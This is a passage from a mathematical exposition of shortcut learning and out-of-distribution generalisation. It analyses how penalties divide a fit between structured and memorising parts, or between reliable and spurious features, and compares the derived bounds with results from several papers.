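λ_G Σ w_i² + κ Σ(θ_i − w_i^k)²

With the numbers above, κ is about 0.00128. The table fills in 99.87% of what the structured part misses in training, so an error in the structured part raises the objective by only about a thousandth of what it would without the table. The table does harm during training by removing most of the error that would otherwise push the weights towards the target. Under Q it returns zero, so it adds no error of its own there.

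The losses follow directly. Under Q the error is r, and under P it is κr, so

L_P(f̂) = κ² L_Q(f̂)

Since κ does not depend on k, adding steps multiplies the ID loss and the OOD loss by the same factor. The improvement under P is hard to see only because both numbers are tiny. On a logarithmic scale, the two curves would be parallel.

### Actual losses and the bounds

The objective separates into one term per coordinate. Weights whose target coefficient is zero go to zero, leaving only w_2 to find. For k up to 7, the cap keeps w_2^k below 2, so w_2 ends at 1.1. From k = 8 on, w_2^k can reach 2, but the penalty keeps it very slightly below.

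| k | ID loss | OOD loss | Theorem's lower bound | Theorem's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.81 | 0.81 | 3,800 |
| 4 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1,350 |
| 7 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0026 | 0.0026 | 12.4 |
| 8 | 5.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0.056 |
| 16 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0.051 |

The theorem bounds the ID loss by δ ≈ 0.0051 for every k, which is already almost 4,000 times the true loss at k = 1.

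The lower bound on the OOD loss is exact up to k = 7, because training returns the best available structured function and the table adds nothing under Q. At k = 8, the structured error ε and the bound are both zero, but the true loss is slightly positive. The sharper bound replaces ε with the training loss of the learned structured part and is exact for every k.

The upper bound is very loose. From k = 1 to k = 7, the OOD loss falls from 0.81 to 0.0026. A predictor that always returns zero has a loss of 4, and the bound at k = 7 is still three times that. The bound becomes informative only at k = 8, where Xue and colleagues use it to prove that going from one step to eight lowers the OOD loss by at least 0.754. Nearly all of that improvement has already happened by k = 7, but the bound there is too loose to prove any of it.

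Most of the slack comes from one step in the proof, which bounds the shortcut's penalty by comparing the trained predictor with a predictor made of a structured function and an empty table. At k = 7 this step gives an upper bound of 0.0026 on the shortcut's penalty, but the actual penalty is almost 800 times smaller. Using the actual penalty in the rest of the proof gives a loss bound of 0.016, about six times the true loss.

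The reduced objective gives a better bound with less work. At the trained weights, it is at most its value at the best structured function, κε + ρ. Dropping the weight penalty and dividing by κ gives

ε ≤ L_Q(f̂) ≤ ε + ρ/κ

The new upper bound is 0.84 at k = 1, 0.012 at k = 7 and 0.0093 at k = 8. It is still far above the true loss at k = 8, but it would have been enough to prove most of the improvement by k = 7. The bound relies on knowing exactly how well the table can fit any residual, which the general theorem does not assume.

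### Changing one penalty

Suppose λ_G stays at 10⁻⁵ and k at 8, and the penalty on the table becomes weaker.

| λ_H | Learned coefficient w_2^8 (target 2) | ID loss | OOD loss | Theorem's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.999 | 5.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.056 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.94 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0035 | 5.6 |
| 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.72 | 6.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.080 | 24 |
| 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 | 25 |
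| 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 6.6 × 10⁻¹² | 4 | 56 |

In the last two rows, the trained predictor does not use the structured part. It is a lookup table with almost no error under P and the same OOD loss as a predictor that always returns zero. The structured class still contains the target, so ε is zero in every row. The theorem still holds, but its bounds allow any OOD loss from zero to far more than always returning zero would give.

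This follows from the objective. Representing the target with the structured part alone takes w_2 ≈ 1.09 and adds a penalty of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Representing it with the table alone gives an objective of 4κ. This is 0.0051 when λ_H is 10⁻⁵, over 400 times the structured part's penalty, but 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ when λ_H is 10⁻⁸, less than half that penalty.

The change is abrupt because of the repeated multiplication: a coefficient α requires a weight of α^(1/k), so its penalty is λ_G α^(2/k). For k = 1, this is the usual squared penalty, and training shrinks the coefficient gradually. For k of 3 or more, the penalty rises steeply near zero and then flattens, so halving the coefficient reduces the penalty little. Training therefore either keeps most of the coefficient or sets it to zero.

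More steps therefore do not always help. With λ_H = 10⁻⁸, the OOD loss is 3.14 at k = 1 and rises to 4 from k = 2 on, even though ε falls from 0.81 to zero by k = 8. Repetition also increases the weight penalty for small coefficients relative to large ones. A coefficient of 2 requires a squared weight of 4 at k = 1 and 1.19 at k = 8, while a coefficient of 0.05 requires 0.0025 at k = 1 and 0.47 at k = 8. If the target had a further coefficient of 0.05, training with the original penalties and k = 8 would leave it entirely to the table, and the OOD loss would be about 0.0025 instead of 3.4 × 10⁻⁷. At k = 1, training would recover that coefficient almost exactly.

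Even with penalties that favour the structured part, training may not find it. When k is at least 3, w_2 = 0 is a local minimum of the reduced objective, because w_2^k is negligible near zero compared with the penalty on w_2². With the original penalties and k = 8, gradient descent that keeps the table at its best values shrinks w_2 to zero from any starting point below about 0.28, and the OOD loss ends at 4. The theorem does not cover this outcome because it applies only to exact minima.

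### Shrinking both penalties together

Dividing the reduced objective by κ does not move its minimum, and leaves

(λ_G/κ) Σ w_i² + Σ(θ_i − w_i^k)², where λ_G/κ = λ_G/(λ_H M) + λ_G

The learned weights, and so the OOD loss, depend on the penalties only through λ_G/κ. When λ_G is small, the second term of this expression hardly matters, and the weights depend mainly on the ratio of the two penalties divided by M. The overall strength of the penalties therefore matters little once both are small. At k = 8, training keeps the structured part if λ_G/κ is below about 3.42 and drops it otherwise.

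This is clearest when the two penalties are equal. At k = 8, lowering both from 1 to 0.01 reduces the OOD loss from 0.006 to 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. Lowering them further to 10⁻⁵ reduces it to 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, and after that the loss barely changes. Over the same range, the theorem's constant C2 = 4 + 6/(λM) rises from about 4 to 4,691.5, and it keeps growing without limit as the penalties shrink. The upper bound stays near 0.056 at k = 8 because ρ shrinks as C2 grows. At k = 7, where ε is positive, nothing offsets the growth of C2. With both penalties at 10⁻⁹, the bound is over 100,000, while the true loss is still 0.0026.

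When the penalty is exactly zero, any weights can fit the training data, because the table can supply whatever they miss on the 128 training corners. Nothing keeps the table entries for Q at zero either, so the OOD loss could be anything. An arbitrarily weak penalty is enough to select one solution, but without it the solution depends on the starting point and the training algorithm.

Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, proved a similar result for kernel regression, which predicts using a measure of similarity between inputs (the kernel). They added a low, very narrow spike to a smooth kernel, which gave each training point a little extra similarity to itself and almost none to its neighbours, and then fitted noisy data exactly with no explicit penalty. The spikes corrected the smooth part's errors at the training points and fell to nearly zero in between. The smooth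 part was close to an ordinary ridge fit whose penalty strength was the height of the spike. The lookup table is the limiting case of a spike with no width, and λ_G/(λ_H M) corresponds to its height.

Exact fitting was harmless there because the spikes were so narrow. Haas and colleagues showed that, for a range of standard kernels without spikes, fitting the noise leaves an error on new inputs that does not vanish with more data if the number of input dimensions stays fixed.

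### The number of training inputs

M appears in the ratio because the table needs a separate entry for each training input, while the structured part uses the same weights for all of them. With λ_G = 10⁻⁵ and λ_H = 10⁻⁸, training favors the structured part over the table once M exceeds about 292. Adding two irrelevant coordinates to the input raises M from 128 to 512, and the OOD loss at k = 8 drops from 4 to 0.024. Multiplying both penalties by the same small factor would leave the threshold on M almost unchanged.

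Varma and colleagues predicted the same for grokking, arguing that the critical dataset size depends on how efficiently each part turns parameters into outputs, not on the strength of weight decay. In their experiments with shrinking datasets, networks that had already generalised lost their test accuracy at almost the same dataset size whatever the weight decay. Separate measurements confirmed that memorising requires larger parameters as the dataset grows, while applying the general rule does not.

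Varma and colleagues also found that the less efficient part of their simulated predictor can either vanish or keep a reduced share, depending on how fast outputs grow with the parameters. They use this growth rate to represent the number of layers. The number of steps k has the same effect in the cube example.

### When the table has something useful to store

In the cube example, a heavier penalty on the table never does harm under Q, because the linear rule explains every label. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analyse a case in which a linear rule determines most training labels and the rest are random "facts" that the predictor is supposed to memorise. They measure how well the predictor recalls the facts and how well it applies the rule to new inputs from the same distribution.

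They fit kernels that have a linear component, which can learn the rule, and a nonlinear remainder, which can store facts. Making a component stronger has the same effect as penalising it less. They show that, with very many inputs and dimensions, the ratio of the two strengths is the only property of the kernel that affects the trade-off between recall and generalisation. As in the cube example, this ratio still matters when the overall penalty tends to zero.

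Here, however, the linear component can be too strong. With squared loss, when one label in ten is random, the best ratio of linear to nonlinear strength is about 1.03. At this ratio, the predictor recalls every fact and applies the rule as well as any of these kernels can with squared loss. The predictor learns the rule less well if the linear component is weaker. If it is stronger and the penalty is close to zero, fitting the random labels distorts the linear component, and accuracy on new inputs falls. Raising the overall penalty restores that accuracy, but the predictor then no longer recalls every fact.

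The ratio also matters less with more data. For a fixed share of facts, Farné and colleagues find that the error on new inputs eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples per dimension. Neither the ratio nor the penalty changes the leading term.

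## When the two parts can be told apart and when the structured part transfers

In the cube example, the lookup table can represent the linear rule exactly, and only the penalties keep the rule in the structured part. The same freedom exists whenever adding some function q to g and subtracting it from h gives two functions that still belong to their classes. Since

(g + q) + (h − q) = g + h

every prediction stays the same on every input, so no data from P or Q can show which split is correct. The split still matters to the theorem of Xue and colleagues, because moving q changes both the structured part's training loss and the failure constant C.

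The boat example is a milder case. The outline and the background give the same label on every training picture, but they are different functions, and one picture of a boat on a road would distinguish them.

### How far the data determine the split

The two-input predictor of Simchowitz and colleagues has the form s(u) + c(v), where s comes from a simpler class of functions than c. Under both P and Q, the target is s\*(u) + c\*(v) plus random noise that has mean zero given the inputs.

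If u and v are the same input, and the sum s\* + c\* belongs to both classes, either part can supply the whole sum while the other stays at zero. If u and v are independent, the only remaining freedom is a constant that can move from one part to the other. For the cases in between, Simchowitz and colleagues define the conditional bias of s,

β(v) = E_P[s(u) − s\*(u) | v]

which is the average error of s over training examples with a given v. Because β depends only on v, the complex part can cancel it by learning c\* − β. The rest of the error, s − s\* − β, averages zero at every v, so no function of v can reduce it.

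Suppose u and v are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8 in training, and s is too large by 0.5u. The mean squared error of s alone is 0.25, and its conditional bias given v is 0.4v. If the complex part subtracts this bias, the error of the sum is 0.5u − 0.4v, which has a mean square of 0.09 under P. If u and v are independent under Q, the mean square rises to 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 from s alone because the correction relied on the correlation.

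### A bound that treats the two errors separately

Simchowitz and colleagues divide the excess training loss, meaning the loss beyond that of the true function, into two parts:

E_s = E_P[(s − s\* − β)²] and E_c = E_P[(c − c\* + β)²]

The excess loss under P is exactly E_s + E_c. Squaring the total error also produces a cross term, the average of (s − s\* − β)(c − c\* + β), but this is zero under P because, for a fixed v, the second factor is constant and the first averages to zero. The cross term may not be zero under Q, because β is an average under P, but the sum of the two squared errors is still at least half the squared total error.

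Let ν_uv be the largest factor by which the shift multiplies the probability of any set of pairs (u, v), and ν_v the corresponding factor for v alone. The error c − c\* + β depends only on v, so a change in how u and v go together can't make it larger. Hence

excess loss under Q ≤ 2(ν_uv E_s + ν_v E_c)

The standard bound multiplies the whole excess loss by the larger factor, giving ν_uv (E_s + E_c).

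In an invented example, u is the background colour and v is the image of the object. Pictures in which the two clash, such as a boat on a road, make up 5% of pictures under P and 50% under Q, so ν_uv is 10. The distribution of objects is the same under P and Q, so ν_v is 1.

| Error of the simple part, E_s | Error of the complex part, E_c | Standard bound | Bound with separate errors |
|---|---|---|---|
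| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.101 | 0.022 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.101 | 0.200 |

Treating the two parts separately helps only if most of the error lies in the complex part. If most of it lies in the simple part, the new bound is about twice as large as the standard one.

Bounds based on probability ratios can also be looser than necessary. In the example with correlated normal inputs, ν_uv is infinite because some pairs that are common under Q are vanishingly rare under P. Simchowitz and colleagues show that ν_uv can be replaced by the largest factor by which the simple part's error can grow. For linear s, that factor is 0.41/0.09, or about 4.6. It resembles the right half of the transfer premise, applied to the simple part's error after subtracting β.

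### Finite samples

The bound is useful only if E_s is small when training fits both parts at once. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this under an assumption they call conditional completeness, which requires the complex class to be rich enough to absorb the conditional bias of any simple function that training might plausibly return. The assumption holds when u and v are independent and the complex class allows any constant to be added. It also holds when both classes are linear and the inputs are jointly normal, or when the average of u changes smoothly with v and the complex class contains all functions that are as smooth.

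With n training examples, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the excess loss under Q is then at most

ν_uv (rate_s + rate_c² + σ²/n) + ν_v rate_c

where σ² is the variance of the noise, and rate_s and rate_c are the usual speeds at which the error of each class falls with n. The larger shift factor multiplies only the square of the complex class's rate. For a class with d parameters, the rate is d/n. For richer classes, it depends on how many functions are needed to approximate every member to within a tolerance t. If the logarithm of that number grows like t to the power −4, the rate is n^(−1/4). With 10,000 examples this is 0.1, while its square is 0.01.

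The squared term uses a stricter measure of complexity, in which the approximation must hold at every data point, not just on average. For finite classes, the general theorem doesn't improve on the standard bound. Simchowitz and colleagues get an improvement by also limiting how far a function's rare large values can exceed its typical size.

All of this error vanishes as n grows, so the bound doesn't cover a shortcut that persists however much training data there is.

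### Simple features and reliable features

Simchowitz and colleagues tested whether trained networks tolerate shifts in simple features better than shifts in complex ones. They called a feature simpler if a network trained to predict that feature, or a quantity that depends on it, had a smaller gap between training and test performance.

In a synthetic test, the target was the sum of two randomly generated networks, each with its own input. One part was more complex, with six input dimensions instead of three, or 4,096 hidden units instead of 32. Each input came from one of two clusters, and one cluster supplied 1% of the 100,000 training examples. Raising that share to between 10% and 99% increased the error less when the change was in the simpler part's input. The same was true of a trained network that received both inputs together and did not have to add two separate functions.

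They then turned to photographs and satellite images, where they measured simplicity as follows:

| Data | Simpler feature (training, test accuracy) | More complex feature (training, test accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | Background (1.00, 0.96) | Bird type (1.00, 0.88) |
| Satellite images | World region (0.74, 0.69) | Land use (0.71, 0.59) |
| Faces | Baldness (0.991, 0.988) | Big lips (0.80, 0.72) |

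A classifier for bird type lost less accuracy when the share of land backgrounds changed than when the share of waterbirds changed. Classifiers for land use and for combinations of the two facial attributes showed the same pattern. A robot arm trained to push an object also performed better under changes in the object's mass than under changes in the damping of its own joints.

In the bird pictures, the spurious feature, the background, is the simpler one. A feature is "simple" here if it is easy to learn from few examples, whether or not its relation to the label will last. Xue and colleagues instead assume that the constrained part is also the reliable one. The bird experiment is also weak evidence about shortcuts, because changing the share of waterbirds changes the share of each label. Accuracy can then change because the classifier recognises one kind of bird better than the other, even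 if it ignores backgrounds.

### Measuring reliance without a split

Reliance on a spurious feature can be defined from the predictor's outputs alone, which avoids having to choose a split. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, divide the input into a core feature and a spurious feature. Under P, the spurious feature carries information about the target that the core feature lacks. Under Q, it carries none, so among inputs with the same core feature, the target and the spurious feature are independent. For a predictor f, let

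f̄(core) = E_Q[f | core]

be the average output over all values of the spurious feature, with the core feature held fixed. By their definition, f relies on the spurious feature if f differs from f̄ with positive probability under Q. They show that

L_Q(f) = L_Q(f̄) + E_Q[(f − f̄)²]

so the OOD loss is the loss of the averaged predictor plus the variance that the spurious feature causes.

This follows from writing the error f − z as (f̄ − z) + (f − f̄). Squaring and averaging gives the two terms above, plus twice the average of (f̄ − z)(f − f̄). For a fixed core feature, f̄ is constant, z varies independently of the spurious feature, and f varies only with the spurious feature. The average of the product is therefore the product of the averages, which is zero because f − f̄ averages zero by definition.

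The averaged predictor depends only on f, Q and the choice of core feature, so moving a function q from g to h doesn't change the identity. The derivation doesn't use the condition on P, and f need not minimise any objective.

The first table of boat and truck predictors included the average of an outline predictor and a background predictor, which had an OOD loss of 0.60. With the outline as the core feature and the backgrounds shuffled, f̄ is half the outline predictor's output. The loss of f̄ is 0.35, and the background adds a variance of 0.25. Removing the background's influence would therefore lower the loss only to 0.35, not to the outline predictor's 0.20, because the outline's contribution would still be half as large as it should be.

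Neither term on the right can be negative, so each is a lower bound on the OOD loss. In the earlier example where the background had the smaller penalty, the loss of 1.64 is the sum of 0.83 for the averaged predictor and 0.81 for the variance, while the theorem's lower bound was zero. Estimating the variance term requires predictions on inputs that share a core feature but differ in the spurious one, but no labels. It also requires knowing which feature is spurious and how often each of its values will occur under Q.

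The independence under Q must be exact. Under P, where the background is still informative, the two terms for the averaged boat predictor add up to 0.28, but its loss is 0.105 because the background corrects some of the outline's mistakes, which makes the cross term negative.

Tanaka and colleagues looked for this kind of reliance in models that predict which of two optimisation algorithms will find the lower value of a function. The models' inputs were 59 statistics computed from a sample of the function's values. Both algorithms use only the order of these values, so stretching the scale unevenly while preserving the order does not change their searches. For their Rubber Ruler Test, they trained models on 2,400 problems, then tested them on 240 others before and after random stretching. The stretching changed 23 of the statistics but not the target on any problem.

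They scored the models by R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain:

| Inputs to the model | R² before stretching | R² after stretching |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 statistics | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Only the 36 that stretching leaves unchanged | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| All statistics, computed from ranks | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Statistics from values and from ranks together | 0.85 | 0.25 |

For the model with all 59 statistics, the squared loss rose from 15% to 77% of the target's variance. The target was the same, so the whole increase came from changes in the predictions. Four more random draws of the stretching gave lower R² values, between −0.04 and 0.13. The last row of the table shows that the model still relied on the other statistics when it was given the rank statistics.

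The comparison between the first two rows is less certain than the drop itself. The gap of 0.22 after stretching has a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.34 for the 24 families of functions used. Allowing for a different choice of families widens the interval to −0.10 to 0.62. The identity applies only in part, because the 23 statistics contain some information that remains valid after stretching.

Training on both the original problems and stretched copies reduced this reliance. With both kinds of statistics as inputs, R² reached 0.69 on problems stretched in ways not used in training, but fell from 0.85 to 0.76 on the original problems.

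For models restricted to ranks or to the 36 unchanged statistics, neither the input nor the target changes under stretching, so the transfer constant γ is 1. That holds only for this shift and these algorithms. When Tanaka and colleagues tested on families of functions missing from training, the median R² was negative for every set of inputs, including ranks. Ranks also failed for two algorithms that use the values themselves, with an R² of −0.95 after the transformation.

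### Sparse predictors

Building in an invariance requires knowing the shift in advance. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove a guarantee for classifiers that use only a few features, without specifying beforehand which features will shift. There are n features in total, and both the true rule and the learned classifier use at most k of them. Let A be the set of features that at least one of the two uses. With a number of training examples of order

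(d + k log n)/η

up to logarithmic factors, it is very likely that every such classifier that fits all the examples has an error rate of at most η. This holds under P and under every Q that gives the features in A the same joint distribution. Here d is the VC dimension of the classifiers on any k features, which is the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way. The term k log n is the price of not knowing which features matter.

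The proof is short. Whether the classifier disagrees with the true rule depends only on the features in A, so the error rate is the same under P and Q, however the features outside A change. Standard learning theory bounds the error rate under P, and therefore under Q.

The two distributions can differ on A, as long as any event in A with probability at least η under Q has at least r times that probability under P, for some positive r. The number of examples needed then grows by a factor of about 1/r. If r is 0.1, for example, a combination of features that makes up 5% of the shifted data must make up at least 0.5% of the training data.

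Matching P and Q on the true rule's features alone would not be enough. Aaronson and colleagues give the example of a label equal to x_1, where another feature x_2 is 0 throughout training. A classifier that returns x_1 when x_2 is 0 and the opposite when x_2 is 1 fits every training example, but it is always wrong if x_2 is always 1 under Q. Limiting classifiers to one feature excludes it. They propose the same restriction as an answer to Nelson Goodman's "grue" riddle, which asks why evidence that emeralds are green is not equally good evidence that they are green until some future date and blue afterwards. The second hypothesis depends on the date as well as the kind of stone.

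Sparsity does not help when the shortcut is itself a single feature. When the outline and the background agree on every training picture, a classifier that uses either one alone is perfect on those pictures. Shuffling the backgrounds changes the joint distribution of the two features but not the distribution of either one. The theorem therefore still covers the outline classifier, for which A contains only the outline, but not the background classifier. It is impossible to tell from the training data which of the two the theorem covers.

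Sparsity alone does not give a small transfer constant. If P and Q match on a fixed set of features that determines the label, every function of those features has the same loss under both, and γ is 1. But the class of all sparse functions also includes the background classifier, which has zero loss under P and high loss under Q, so no finite γ works for that class.

Sparsity depends on how the data are represented, since rotating the coordinates can spread one feature over many. Aaronson and colleagues prove a similar result for classifiers that depend on a few linear combinations of the features, but the number of examples required grows in proportion to n instead of log n.

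They also trained a logistic regression on census data from California to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year, and tested it in Texas. The model had a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, which sets many of them to zero. They varied the strength of the penalty and averaged the results over five random splits of the 81,451 Californian records. The table shows the accuracy averaged over the two income classes.

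| Columns used (of 711) | California, held-out data | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.825 | 0.817 |
| 102 | 0.875 | 0.868 |
| 311 | 0.877 | 0.865 |
| 604 | 0.877 | 0.854 |
| 702 | 0.876 | 0.773 |

As the number of columns the model uses rises from 102 to 702, accuracy in California hardly changes, while accuracy in Texas falls by almost ten percentage points. Someone choosing between the models on held-out Californian data would have had almost no reason to prefer the sparser one. The denser models also used columns whose distributions differed more between the states. But weakening the penalty both adds columns and lets the weights grow, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of sparsity. Aaronson and colleagues say that it also does not verify the theorem's condition, because they compared the columns one at a time and do not know which features the true rule uses.

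### Additive predictors

Shuffling backgrounds changes how features occur together, and the sparsity theorem does not allow this change among the features in A. Dong and Ma (2023) do allow it in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*. They prove that a sum of arbitrary functions, each applied to its own subset of the features, can extrapolate to unseen distributions if the covariance matrix of the features is well-conditioned, meaning that no combination of features varies far less in training than the others. According to Simchowitz and colleagues, the work focuses on shifts that change the joint distribution but preserve the distribution of each feature, and on features that are discrete or normally distributed.

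A case with two features shows why the covariance matters. Let x_1 and x_2 each be +1 or −1 equally often, with correlation ρ under P and zero under Q. Any function of a feature with two values is a constant plus a multiple of that feature. So if the target is also additive, the error of an additive predictor has the form b_0 + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2, and

L_P = b_0² + b_1² + b_2² + 2ρ b_1 b_2

L_Q = b_0² + b_1² + b_2²

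Since 2|b_1 b_2| is at most b_1² + b_2², it follows that

L_Q ≤ L_P / (1 − |ρ|)

L_P is also at most (1 + |ρ|) L_Q, so the whole class satisfies the transfer premise with γ = 1/(1 − |ρ|). If the features agree in 95% of training examples, ρ is 0.9 and γ is 10. If they agree in 99.9%, γ is 500. If they always agree, no finite γ exists, and the training data cannot determine how much of the prediction should come from each feature.

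Additive predictors also exclude the classifier that reverses its answer when x_2 changes, because that rule depends on the product of the two features. If a feature never varies in training, its contribution still can't be distinguished from a constant. Dong and Ma note that even two-layer neural networks are not guaranteed to extrapolate beyond the range of the training inputs without further assumptions about the shift.

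## How a ridge penalty divides the fit between reliable and spurious features

When two features are imperfectly correlated, squared loss on unlimited training data determines how much weight each gets. A ridge penalty changes those weights and can move weight onto a spurious feature even when the reliable feature predicts the target perfectly.

### Two correlated features

Let the target equal a reliable feature x, and let y be a spurious feature. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation under P is α, between 0 and 1. Training chooses the weights that minimise

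E_P[(w_x x + w_y y − x)²] + λ(w_x² + w_y²)

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

(1 + λ) w_x + α w_y = 1 and α w_x + (1 + λ) w_y = α

with the solution

w_x = (1 + λ − α²) / ((1 + λ)² − α²) and w_y = αλ / ((1 + λ)² − α²)

At λ = 0 the weights on x and y are 1 and 0, which is the correct predictor. Any positive λ gives y some weight, because lowering w_x slightly below 1 reduces the penalty in proportion to the change. A small weight on y then restores most of the lost output and adds a penalty proportional only to its square. The weight on y peaks at λ = √(1 − α²), where w_x is one half. Beyond this, both weights shrink towards zero.

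The table uses α = 0.9. The last two columns give the OOD loss when x and y are independent under Q and when their correlation reverses to −0.9.

| λ | w_x | w_y | ID loss | OOD loss, independent | OOD loss, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.952 | 0.043 | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.015 | 0.126 | 0.238 |
| 0.436 | 0.500 | 0.313 | 0.066 | 0.348 | 0.630 |
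| 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 | 0.154 | 0.473 | 0.791 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.720 | 0.843 | 0.967 |

If the correlation between x and y is c, the loss is (1 − w_x)² + w_y² − 2c(1 − w_x)w_y. At λ = 0.1 the first two terms are 0.076 and 0.051. Under P the third term subtracts 0.111 from their sum, because y makes up for most of the reduction in x's contribution. The third term is zero if the features are independent, and it adds to the loss if the correlation is reversed.

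Separate penalties λ_x and λ_y show where the weight on y comes from:

w_y = αλ_x / ((1 + λ_x)(1 + λ_y) − α²)

The numerator contains only the penalty on x. If training penalises y alone, the correct predictor has no loss and no penalty, so training returns it. If training penalises x alone, with λ_x = 0.1, the weights on x and y become 0.655 and 0.310, and the OOD loss with independent features rises from 0.126 to 0.215. As λ_x grows without limit, the weights approach 0 and 0.9, and this loss approaches 1.81. The weights change gradually, unlike in the cube example, where the structured part dropped out abruptly.

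With equal penalties, the theorem of Xue and colleagues gives little information about this case. Its lower bound is zero, as in the boats example. With a_P = a_Q = 1/λ and ρ = λ, its upper bound is 4λ + 6, while a predictor that always returns 0 has a loss of 1.

### Measuring reliance by a covariance

To measure reliance on the spurious feature, Bombari and Mondelli replace x in an input (x, y) with an independent draw x̃, which is like putting a random object in front of the original background. Their measure, called S here, is the covariance between the predictor's output on (x̃, y) and the label of the original x. In the two-feature example, S = αw_y, which is about 0.20 at λ = 0.1.

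A predictor that ignores y has S = 0, but S can also be 0 when the predictor uses y. If some part of y is unrelated to the label, the output can depend on that part without changing S. The variance term of Tanaka and colleagues would include that dependence.

When Q draws x and y independently, S gives a lower bound on the OOD loss. Suppose that the output on (x̃, y) and the target each have mean 0 and variance 1. Let R be the correlation between the output and the target for x̃. The target for x̃ is independent of the original label, so the output, the new target and the original label have the correlation matrix

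| | Output | New target | Original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | R | S |
| New target | R | 1 | 0 |
| Original label | S | 0 | 1 |

A correlation matrix can't have a negative determinant, and this one's is 1 − R² − S². Hence R is at most √(1 − S²), and

L_Q = 2 − 2R ≥ 2 − 2√(1 − S²)

The bound is 0.04 for S = 0.2, 0.27 for S = 0.5 and 0.8 for S = 0.8.

Ridge predictors usually need rescaling before the bound applies, because the penalty shrinks their outputs. At λ = 0.1 in the two-feature example, the output has a variance of 0.576 under Q. Rescaling the output to unit variance raises S to 0.267. The bound is then 0.072, and the rescaled predictor's loss is 0.090.

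A weaker bound needs no condition on the output's size. The predictor's error on (x̃, y) has covariance S with the original label, because the new target is uncorrelated with that label. If the label has variance 1, the mean squared error is therefore at least S². For the original predictor, this bound is 0.041 and the loss is 0.126.

### Many features and limited data

In Bombari and Mondelli's main setting, x and y are vectors of d numbers each, jointly normal with mean zero. The label is a linear function of x alone, plus independent noise with variance σ². They fit all 2d weights to n examples, with the same ridge penalty λ on each weight.

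If λ is zero and n is at least 2d, least squares returns the true weights plus an error that comes only from the label noise, so S averages zero over the noise. Bombari and Mondelli also prove that S is close to zero in almost every sample when n is much larger than d.

Their Theorem 1 covers λ > 0, with n and d both large and in a fixed proportion. It shows that S is close to the value it would have with unlimited data and a larger penalty, λ_n, which solves

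1 − λ/λ_n = (1/n) tr(Σ(Σ + λ_n I)⁻¹)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of all 2d features. The trace is the sum of v/(v + λ_n) over the principal directions of the data, where v is the variance along each direction. It is roughly the number of directions along which the penalty barely shrinks the fit. The trace is at most 2d, so if 2d is less than n, λ_n is at most λ/(1 − 2d/n). For example, with 800 features and 2,000 examples, λ_n is at most 1.67 times λ.

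If each coordinate of x has correlation α with one coordinate of y and none with the others, the two-feature formula carries over with λ_n in place of λ:

S ≈ α²λ_n / ((1 + λ_n)² − α²)

For general covariances, Bombari and Mondelli derive three upper limits on S. One is the strength of the covariance between x and y. Another falls in proportion to 1/λ_n, since a heavy penalty makes all outputs small. The third matters when the penalty is light. If the coordinates of x are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the noise-free label also has variance 1, it is

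|S| ≤ λ_n (v_max − c_min) / c_min

where v_max is the largest variance of y along any direction, and c_min is the smallest variance that y keeps along any direction once x is known. Bombari and Mondelli use c_min to represent how closely y depends on x, and v_max to represent how simple y is. In the two-feature example, v_max is 1 and c_min is 1 − α² = 0.19. At λ = 0.1 the limit is 0.43, about twice the true value.

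Ridge penalises weights rather than outputs, so a feature's variance affects how much the fit relies on it. If y is multiplied by s, a weight s times smaller gives the same output, which is equivalent to changing the penalty on y from λ to λ/s². At α = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, multiplying y's variance by ten raises its contribution to the output from 0.225 to 0.299 (in units of the original y) and the OOD loss with independent features from 0.126 to 0.202. Dividing the variance by ten instead lowers the contribution to 0.065 and the loss to 0.025. The correlation between y and the target is 0.9 in all three cases.

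The pixels of a background tend to vary together, so a few directions carry much of their variance. Bombari and Mondelli tested the effect of this using 10,000 pictures of boats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They whitened the backgrounds to varying degrees, making the variance more even across directions. With λ fixed at 1, S was higher and the ID test loss was lower when more of the variance lay along a single direction.

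They also varied λ, using simulated normal data and Color-MNIST, a set of handwritten zeros and ones whose colour usually matches the digit. In both cases S was near zero for small λ, then rose and fell as λ increased. S peaked at a λ of about 1 for the simulated data and about 10 for the digits.

### The penalty that minimises in-distribution loss

With noisy labels and limited data, some penalty usually lowers the ID loss. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, when 2d is less than n, their large-sample formula for this loss initially falls as λ increases from zero, but rises once λ is large enough. If the coordinates of x are also uncorrelated with variance 1, S is never negative and rises with λ up to some value λ_C. Under one more condition, the λ with the lowest ID loss is below λ_C, so S is positive and still rising at that λ.

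The further condition is

2d/n ≤ (v₁/4) · min(1, (2v₂/σ²) / (v₂/v₁ + 1)²)

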